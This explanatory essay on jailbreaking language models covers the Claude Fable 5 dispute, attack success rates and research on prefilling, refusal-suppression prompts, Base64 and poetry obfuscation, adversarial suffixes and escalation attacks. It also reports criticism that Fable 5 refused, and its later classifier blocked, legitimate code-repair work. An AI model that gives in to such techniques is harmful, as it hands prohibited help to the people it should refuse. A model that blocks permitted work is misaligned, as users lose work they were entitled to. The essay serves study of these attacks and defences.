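# Jailbreaking language models: deliberate rule-breaking or following the prompt?

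## What is a jailbreak, and whose rule does it break?

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. People typically use jailbreaks to get instructions for making drugs or weapons, working malware, or sexual material about real people. Hobbyists trade these prompts on online forums, and academics and company security teams study them. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US Department of Commerce to restrict a commercial model.

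People tend to describe a successful jailbreak as misconduct, saying that the model "gave in" or "broke its rules". A rival description is that a program that continues text received an unusual text and continued it. Understanding the difference requires knowing where a model's refusals come from.

### Where refusals come from

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of many small steps:

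P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Almost every possible answer has some probability. Training can make an answer extremely unlikely after one prompt but leave it fairly likely after another that asks for the same thing. In these terms, a refusal is a very likely continuation of certain prompts.

The developer sets the model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, including a chemistry manual or an extremist pamphlet, but it has no settled habit of helping or refusing. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, as if writing an exam paper.

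Safety training comes later and teaches the model to refuse some requests while staying helpful on others. Developers usually combine several methods. People write example answers, including refusals, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs they prefer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI system checks outputs against a list of principles written by people, which reduces the work for human raters.

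Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue in *Blind Compliance* that RLHF orients a model toward the approval of whoever is judging it, ahead of factual truth or ethical judgment, and that the newer methods inherit this weakness because they build on the older ratings. They are right about what the training rewards, but we can't tell from the reward scheme alone whether a model trained this way has approval as a goal.

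In each of these methods, the developer uses a written policy to guide thousands of examples and ratings. Training on them gives the model a tendency to behave as the policy describes, rather than a stored rule. That tendency can be narrower or broader than the policy, and nobody can determine its exact boundary in advance.

A chat product also inserts a system prompt before the user's first message. This contains instructions about the model's role, tone and limits, from the developer or from a business that has built something on the model. Users normally don't see it. The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one continuous sequence, so the software adds markers to show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. The fixed pattern of these markers is called the chat template.

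Those markers indicate who is speaking, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the text accordingly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who added passages to a user's message in the style of a model's private reasoning. Models often treated the passages as their own reasoning, even though the markers placed them in the user's message. When the researchers reworded the passages to remove that style but keep the meaning, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results suggest that the models identified the speaker partly by the style of the text.

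### What counts as a jailbreak, and how researchers count them

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read while doing a job for somebody else. For example, a job applicant might put white text on the white background of a CV, telling any AI system that screens it to give a high rating. The recruiter is the victim, and the developer never taught the model to refuse to give favourable ratings. In a jailbreak, the user is the one who wants the forbidden output. The two can overlap, since a hidden instruction may contain a jailbreak.

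The other is altering the weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, which some developers publish, can train the model further on examples of compliance until the refusals fade. This training produces a different function, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input, so the next user who asks plainly will still get a refusal. Jailbreaks are interesting as evidence about a model's state because whatever produced the refusal is still there when the model gives the forbidden answer.

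Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests that an attack gets a model to answer. The rate depends on what counts as an answer. The crudest method uses a program that searches for stock apologies and counts every reply without one as a success. A second language model can score the content of replies using a guide, and a human expert can check whether the instructions in a reply would work. Suppose researchers try an attack on 100 requests, and 80 replies contain no apology, 50 stay on the subject, and 20 contain something a criminal could use. The attack success rate is 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on the test.

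The number of attempts also matters. An attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A success rate therefore means little without the judge and the number of tries. Ackles and Whitson cite a rate of 95% or more for "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a well-known prompt that told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a character free of all restrictions. That figure applies to those models as the original study scored them, not necessarily to current ones. Ackles and Whitson also complain that this style of scoring looks at single responses and ignores the exchange that led to them. More important here, attack success rate measures only the output, so a model that knowingly broke a rule would get the same score as one that never registered the rule.

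### A word from the telephone trade

The word "jailbreak" was used for phones before it was used for chatbots. According to Ackles and Whitson, in the late 2000s and early 2010s it mainly meant getting into the iPhone's file system so that the phone would run programs the owner chose. People who jailbroke iPhones saw themselves as defending the owner's freedom against the manufacturer. The communities that trade chatbot prompts adopted this attitude along with the word, and they often present a jailbroken model as "freed" from its constraints.

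Ackles and Whitson object that this picture is false for the prompts they study, which give the model a character to play. Such a prompt creates a version of the trained model with a new prescribed identity, rather than uncovering the real technology under the approved uses. A forum post, *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, argues more broadly that a model that has learned from all sorts of text can produce all sorts of text, kind or hateful, and that safety training only makes conversations usually settle into one careful, law-abiding manner. On this view, a user who steers away from that manner gets a different persona, no truer than the first, and hasn't released anything that was locked up.

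Commenters under the post replied that they had been thinking of phones, not prisons. Jailbreaking a phone means getting around a limit that its maker set, and these prompts do the same to a model. One commenter added that a jailbroken iPhone can install unapproved apps but is hard to get repaired under warranty. This answers the post's complaint that the new mask has limits of its own, since a jailbroken phone has limits too.

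The reply seems right about the word. The developer trained the model not to produce something and a user got it anyway, so there was a real restriction, even if it wasn't a lock. But the objection is still a useful warning. An iPhone jailbreak alters the software on the device, while a prompt alters nothing that outlasts the conversation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model freed itself just because a user got past the maker's limit. Another commenter disliked the term for the opposite reason, that it suggests the researcher did something unfair, when the researcher has produced evidence that the model was never safe underneath. Both complaints are about what the word implies about the model, and the phone sense is the one to keep because it implies nothing about the model.

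It does, however, require that the maker have set a limit, and that people can tell where the limit runs.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. These included external classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block certain requests. The company told Fortune (2026) that when a classifier blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, would usually answer instead.

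Within days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, documented what they called a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

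The government had a serious argument. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and the case for selling Fable 5 rested on its safeguards. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and reportedly reasoned that if American testers could find it in days, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

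The most detailed outside account is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She had read the research paper because Anthropic showed it to her. The researchers took open-source programs with known vulnerabilities, and some new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", which worked, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris did not consider this a guardrail bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that it was "the model working as intended".

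*The Atlantic* called the document the White House's report, but it seems to have mistaken the source. Moussouris writes of third-party research, and Anthropic later attributed the report behind the directive to Amazon's researchers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, also identifies Amazon as the "trusted partner" whom the government had credited with the discovery. Moussouris doesn't name Amazon, so we can only infer that she read the same report, though the details match closely.

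In its account of 30 June, but not in its first statement, Anthropic reported that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This needn't contradict Moussouris. A test of a security fix commonly works by triggering the flaw in the unfixed program, so the same script can be both a defender's test and a demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

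Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in these findings, and it chose which outside expert saw the paper. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, but the letter is weaker support than it looks because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The government's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, and outsiders know the officials' reasoning mostly through unnamed sources. The comparison with weaker models is the best available evidence that the technique released nothing special. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

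The parties mostly agreed on what the researchers typed and what the model returned, but they disagreed about whether it was a jailbreak because they had different rules in mind. If the rule was "do not help anyone find flaws in software", then the request to fix the code got the model to do what it had just refused to do, and the Amazon researchers were right that it was a jailbreak. If the rule was "do not give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere", nobody broke it. If repairing code was always a permitted use, as Moussouris holds, the model was wrong to refuse at first, and its second answer corrected that mistake.

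Anthropic's position falls between these. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. If a prompt gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers, Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak opens a whole class of them. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. The company thus conceded that its safeguards had failed to block something they were set to block, but denied that it was dangerous. It then trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more ordinary programming work. Within three weeks, Fable 5 would almost always refuse a request that Moussouris considers plainly legitimate. Moussouris has since criticised "trigger-happy guardrails"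 in general, which is an objection to where the rule is drawn.

Calling something a jailbreak presupposes that people have already settled what the rule covers. For instructions on building a nerve agent, the scope is clear enough that nobody disputes it. For computer security it is often unclear, and Anthropic says the industry hasn't even agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability the user gains, across how many tasks, how easily the result can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could obtain the technique. These criteria all concern consequences, so the score doesn't depend on what happened inside the model.

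Anthropic notes that users experience a classifier's block as a refusal by the model. Moussouris reports a refusal only from Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards around it. It is quite possible that a classifier blocked the request for a review and the model never declined anything. In that case, the refusal in "it refused, and then it changed its mind" came from the classifier, and the later compliance came from the model.

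### Two readings of a successful jailbreak

When the rule is clear and the model itself is responsible for refusing, a jailbreak can be read in two ways. The model may have chosen to break the rule, recognizing to some degree that the request was prohibited and answering anyway. Or it may have produced what its training and the prompt made likely, in which case "rule-breaking" describes how the result looks to a person who knows the policy.

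As stated, the second reading is true of every output of a language model. The model's weights and input made that output likely, in the sense of the formula above, and this would hold even for a model that schemed against its makers. A person's brain and circumstances likewise make their crimes likely, but that doesn't settle whether they acted deliberately. For the two readings to compete, the second has to claim that no state in the model both represents the prohibition and shapes the answer in light of it. The first has to claim that some state does both.

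Researchers can look for evidence on this disagreement by testing whether the model registers a disguised request as harmful, though its reply may be word for word the same either way. If the request gets through because the model doesn't register the harm, the model isn't defying a prohibition. The Amazon researchers' "fix this code" may be an example. If the model registers the harm and answers anyway, it may have chosen to break the rule, but a tendency to follow instructions could also have outweighed a tendency to refuse without anything worth calling a decision.

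## Why does rewording a refused request get it answered?

Safety training works from examples, and nobody can write an example for every way of asking. When a model refuses a request, a user can change the wording, format or surrounding text until the model answers. By 2023, internet forums had many prompts that did this, but nobody had a general explanation of why they worked. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed one in *Jailbroken*, arguing that safety training fails in two ways, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Later papers still use these categories to sort attacks.

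### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Training rewards a model for producing likely text, following instructions and refusing certain requests. These goals don't conflict in most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean either ignoring a harmless instruction or producing very unlikely text. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives".

One simple attack tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless, and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to write the phrase. People seldom agree enthusiastically and then decline, so pretraining makes a refusal unlikely after the phrase, and the model goes on to answer. A related attack forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain.

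Mismatched generalization happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. The clearest example is Base64, a standard code for writing data as letters and digits. Large models learn to read it in pretraining, but developers probably include few harmful requests in Base64 among their safety examples. The model may then decode such a request and answer it like any other. Morse code, translation into another language and splitting a sensitive word into pieces work the same way, and researchers call these attacks obfuscation.

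Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They adapted 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing and read the replies themselves. An attack succeeded if the reply was on topic, whether or not it was accurate. These are some of the success rates for the two stronger models:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
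| Must open with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Must open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal wording forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, reversed to invite refusal | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are the best evidence for the theory, because they barely change the prompt's layout and alter only the part that should make the attack work if the theory is right. The numbers are small, though, since 22% against 6% is seven requests against two. The largest combination also succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, and the researchers did not look at those requests while designing their attacks.

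GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, answered only 3% of the Base64 requests. Another 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, which made it easier to attack this way. The researchers concluded that making models bigger would not solve the problem by itself, because bigger models gain new abilities that safety training may not cover. But they had no access to the companies' training data and acknowledged that their evidence for both failures was indirect.

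The objectives in "competing objectives" belong to the training procedure. The trained model may have only two tendencies, one of which outweighs the other, although the name can suggest that it wants to be both helpful and safe and has to choose. Mismatched generalization is just as ambiguous, since a model might fail to recognize a Base64 request as harmful, or it might recognize the harm but never have learned to refuse in that format. Resolving either ambiguity requires measuring the model's internal activations, because success rates are compatible with both explanations.

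### What a false context offers

Framing attacks come closest to giving the model a decision to make. The attacker leaves the request readable but puts it in a context where answering seems proper, such as a lesson, a safety review or a story. Role-play jailbreaks are an elaborate form of framing.

A false context gives the model a reason to comply. If the user really were a toxicologist, answering might be right, and the developer's own policy might allow it. A model that answers because of a false claim is like a pharmacist who fills a forged prescription. The pharmacist acts for a reason, and perhaps carefully, but hasn't decided to break the rule about prescriptions. The success of false contexts is therefore some evidence that models respond to reasons, but little evidence that they defy prohibitions. Banning the word "cannot" is different, because the ban wouldn't make a prohibited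 answer acceptable even if the user were honest.

In practice, attackers mix these techniques, which makes the causes hard to separate. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested mismatched generalization on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, as if for teaching, with an expert role and a demand that the model score its own confidence. The table alone had a success rate of 14.3%, compared with 71.4% for all three elements together. According to the researchers, the model had learned to handle each technique separately but not the combination, and the extra tasks used up "cognitive resources" it needed for judging safety.

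The percentages are less precise than they look because the test covered only seven categories of harm, and the two figures correspond to success in one category and in five. The teaching table and the expert role are also forms of framing, and Shida and colleagues list educational pretexts under competing objectives. Their result therefore shows that a combination of familiar techniques still worked on a model with newer safety training, but it doesn't establish that mismatched generalization was the cause.

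The evidence for overload is weaker still, because nobody measured the load on the model. Adding the confidence score to the contrast table raised the number of categories in which the attack succeeded from one to five. That may be because the score had to be in JSON, a rigid data format that doesn't suit a conversational refusal. Wei and colleagues had already found that asking for JSON got GPT-4 to answer 34% of their requests.

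### The first few words of an answer

Jailbreaks work in large part because safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the pretrained and safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers fed harmful answers to both versions of each model and compared the probabilities they assigned to every next token. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

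To see why this matters, split the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into its first token and the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so safety training can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. If that token appears for any reason, the rest of the answer can follow almost as readily as it did before safety training.

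Two experiments suggest that whether a model answers a harmful request depends heavily on how its reply begins. The pretrained version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version normally refused all of these instructions. When the researchers started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with the first forty tokens, in 57.0%. This technique, called prefilling, requires a model or an interface that lets the user write part of the reply.

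Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to how models are trained. People who write training examples don't start giving bomb instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it rarely produces harmful openings that training could teach it to recover from. The researchers wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through, and trained the chat model on them together with ordinary requests. The success rate of attacks that prefilled five tokens of the answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method that affects later parts of the answer. It suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

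Llama-2 often kept going once it had started a harmful answer, whereas a person who had decided not to help could stop after a few agreeable words. A few hundred training examples largely fixed this, so it looks more like the model hadn't learned to stop partway through than like a change of mind after the first few tokens. The model may still have detected the harm, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer goes on.

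### A toy calculation

A toy example shows how small a change can turn a refusal into an answer. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and the beginning settles the rest. The model gives each possible opening a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. If r is the logit for refusal and c the logit for compliance, then

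P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − c))

If the score for refusal is 4 higher than the score for compliance, refusal has a probability of 0.98. If a prompt adds 5 to the score for compliance, the probability of refusal falls to 0.27. These numbers are invented, and a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, not two. But the arithmetic is the same whether the extra 5 came from a plausible false context, a line of Base64 or a string of punctuation marks, so we can't infer what kind of change to the prompt caused a large swing in behaviour from the size of the swing.

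An attacker can also retry the same prompt. At the original odds, each try has a probability of about 0.018 of getting compliance, so 100 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 0.84. An attacker who controls the sampling settings can raise the temperature, which divides the logits, to make unlikely openings more common. At temperature 2, refusal's lead of 4 shrinks to 2, each try succeeds with probability 0.12, and ten tries have a 72% chance of at least one success. Small random changes to the prompt between tries serve the same purpose.

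The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If a 2% average comes from a few requests that the model often answers, and it never answers the others, repetition helps hardly at all. Repetition helped a great deal on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Qi and colleagues sampled replies under varied settings and the attack succeeded on 54.9% of one set of harmful requests and 84.3% of another. Their deeper training cut these rates to 11.3% and 1.0%.

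Repeated sampling is hard to describe as getting the model to decide differently. If the prompt and settings are the same each time, the probabilities for the first token are too, and the sampling software uses a random number to pick the token. If the 100th try succeeds after 99 refusals, nothing in the model distinguishes that run from the others before the first token is picked. If the model chose to break a rule, it must have done so later, while continuing from the opening that was sampled.

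### Adversarial suffixes

Instead of waiting for a lucky opening, an attacker can search for text that makes one likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated this search. They left the harmful request x intact and added a suffix s, chosen to make a compliant opening t as probable as possible:

maximize over s: P(t | x, s)

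The opening t is a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. It contains none of the harmful content because the researchers expected the model to supply that once it had started. Restating the request matters because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word. The search repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that raise the probability of t. It needs access to a model's weights to find promising swaps efficiently. The resulting suffix doesn't have to make sense to a person.

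Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to build a single suffix that worked on 98% of 100 new ones for Vicuna-7B, an open model, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers couldn't see. When a request counted as answered if any of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, about half for GPT-4 (the paper gives both 46.9% and 53.6%) and 2.1% for Claude 2. The researchers suspected that the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. These results are for models from 2023, and Shida and colleagues report that the latest models are better defended against such suffixes.

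Suffix attacks don't fit neatly into the scheme of two failures, because the suffix gives no instruction that competes with safety and the request stays in plain English. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) proposed a further weakness, lack of robustness, in which safety training covers a kind of harmful request too thinly to withstand a small disturbance. The shallowness of safety training also explains part of the effect. Qi and colleagues found that deeper training reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. The remaining 19% suggests that suffixes don't work only by changing the opening words of the reply.

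A meaningless suffix added to a request contains no reason to comply, such as a claim that the user is a doctor, a promise or an objection to the rule. It therefore doesn't work by persuading the model, which is probably the best behavioural evidence that a jailbreak merely triggers an output. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a cause that is not a reason can still lead to a deliberate act. Being drunk is no reason to insult an employer, for example, but a drunk employee may well mean the insult. A suffix could in principle weaken whatever holds a model back and leave some other goal to produce the answer. Anyone who claims this would need evidence of that goal beyond the attack itself.

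### Long prompts and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Other attacks build up to the prohibited request. In gradual escalation, the user starts with an innocent subject and moves toward the prohibited one over several messages. Shida and colleagues cite one such attack, Crescendo, with a success rate above 70%, and point out that a defence that examines one message at a time is likely to miss it because each message looks harmless. In many-example prompting, the attacker fills a single message with sample exchanges in which an assistant answers prohibited questions, then adds the real question at the end. Language models readily pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, which can lead them to answer that question too.

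Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason why more text should help the attacker. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved source has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that a sentence from the ill-behaved source is on average more probable there than in the well-behaved one, by at least β on a logarithmic scale. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and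 its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

By Bayes' rule, text typical of the ill-behaved source is evidence that the next sentence will come from it too. Suppose α, the prior probability of that source, is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely under the ill-behaved source as under the well-behaved one. After three sentences the odds are about even, and after four they are 100 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour. If safety training makes α 100 times smaller, the attacker needs only one more sentence to reach the same odds.

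In a variant of the theorem for conversations, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them. This may help explain why gradual escalation works better than asking bluntly and then arguing, since it avoids an early refusal that would make later ones more likely.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy of the model to write disagreeable statements, then fed those statements to the original model. Within a few sentences, the original model's output shifted toward the copy's behaviour, roughly as the theory predicts.

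The paper's summary is that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be prompted. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but the proof requires much more than that. It assumes the model contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt and always stays distinct from the rest, and nobody has shown that a real model divides up in this way. The researchers say they had no natural way to extract such components, so they used a specially trained copy as a stand-in. The theorem also applies to scores for single sentences, and a disagreeable remark is much easier to produce than several pages of correct technical instructions. No prompt can bring out knowledge that the model lacks, and an external safeguard may block a prompt whose existence the theorem guarantees.

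The theorem explains why making a behaviour rare without removing it is risky, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model will reveal a particular secret. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, still lists whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable among the field's fundamental problems. In the mathematics, the prompt changes the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing, and the behaviour changes with that estimate, without any step at which anything decides to break a rule.

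### Harmful requests in verse

A readable rewording can also work. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems in English and Italian. Each poem described a scene in metaphors and ended with an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20 poems, Claude Opus 4.1 to 35% of them, GPT-5 to 10%, and the small GPT-5 nano to none.

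The paper gives no success rate for prose versions of those 20 requests, so the 62% figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed. In a larger experiment, the researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse, and the average success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07%. The increase varied greatly by company, which weakens the title's claim that the method is "universal". Rates for DeepSeek's models went from 9.90% to 72.04%, and for Anthropic's from 2.11% to 5.24%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was slightly lower in verse than in prose.

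The scoring is also a reason for some caution. Three language models judged the replies, with people checking a sample, and a reply could count as unsafe if it engaged willingly with the request, even without usable instructions. Bisconti and colleagues note that AI judges tend to overcount harmful replies, but describe their own rates as a probable lower bound. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. The rise from prose to verse is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because the same judges scored both.

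*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) connects these results with mismatched generalization: models learned to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary instructional prose, and the refusals don't carry over to verse. This is plausible, but the poems also use metaphor and some narrative, and the original study didn't test which of these features mattered. Narrative can work as framing by suggesting a literary purpose, whereas metre and rhyme give the model no more reason to comply than Base64 does.

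When a reply contained real instructions for the prohibited task, the model must have worked out the request from the poem's metaphors, but it may not have recognized that the request was prohibited. The low scores are ambiguous too, because the judges counted a reply as safe if it treated the poem as merely a poem. GPT-5 nano may have recognized all 20 requests and refused them, or it may not have understood some of them.

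## Why do some models resist prompts that others follow?

The poetry experiments showed that a jailbreak can work every time on one company's model and hardly ever on another's. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a much larger comparison, in which it found hundreds of reusable attacks on two leading models and none on two others.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 present the harmful request, for example as the missing part of a fictional document the model has to complete. The rest add something to the request, such as a persona, an encoding, or invented earlier exchanges in which the assistant complied. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers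 drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built another 500 by hand.

They tried all 1,500 attacks on each model, using harmful requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The first round used eight requests per domain, and the second used 24 new ones. An attack had to work on at least half the requests in each round to advance. The final round used all 72 requests in the domain, and an attack that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

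| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

There were 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many share most of their parts, so the number of separate weaknesses is smaller. Still, 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain.

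The first two costs are averages, which divide the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who tests attacks one by one, drops weak ones early and stops at the first success. That estimate, which allows for near-duplicates, is $206 for Grok in cyber. For the two weaker models, it ranges from $102 to $581 in every domain except biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain seems too strong, since even the expert found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

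The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical bound, because the search never succeeded. If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in the pool would work, since

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An attacker using the same toolkit should therefore expect to try more than 300 attacks to find one that works. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different method.

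A language model scored the replies for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a reply counted as a jailbreak only if it passed on all three. The researchers checked 600 replies by hand and found that this procedure wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the true counts are probably higher. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, so the counts don't measure how much a criminal would gain.

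The weaker models, Grok and Gemini, seem to have learned to refuse such requests, but the jailbreaks got around their refusals. In chemistry and explosives, where outside experts disagreed most about how harmful the requests were, the researchers also gave the models the requests without any jailbreak and asked whether the requests were harmful. Every model classified almost all of them as harmful and didn't comply.

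### The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

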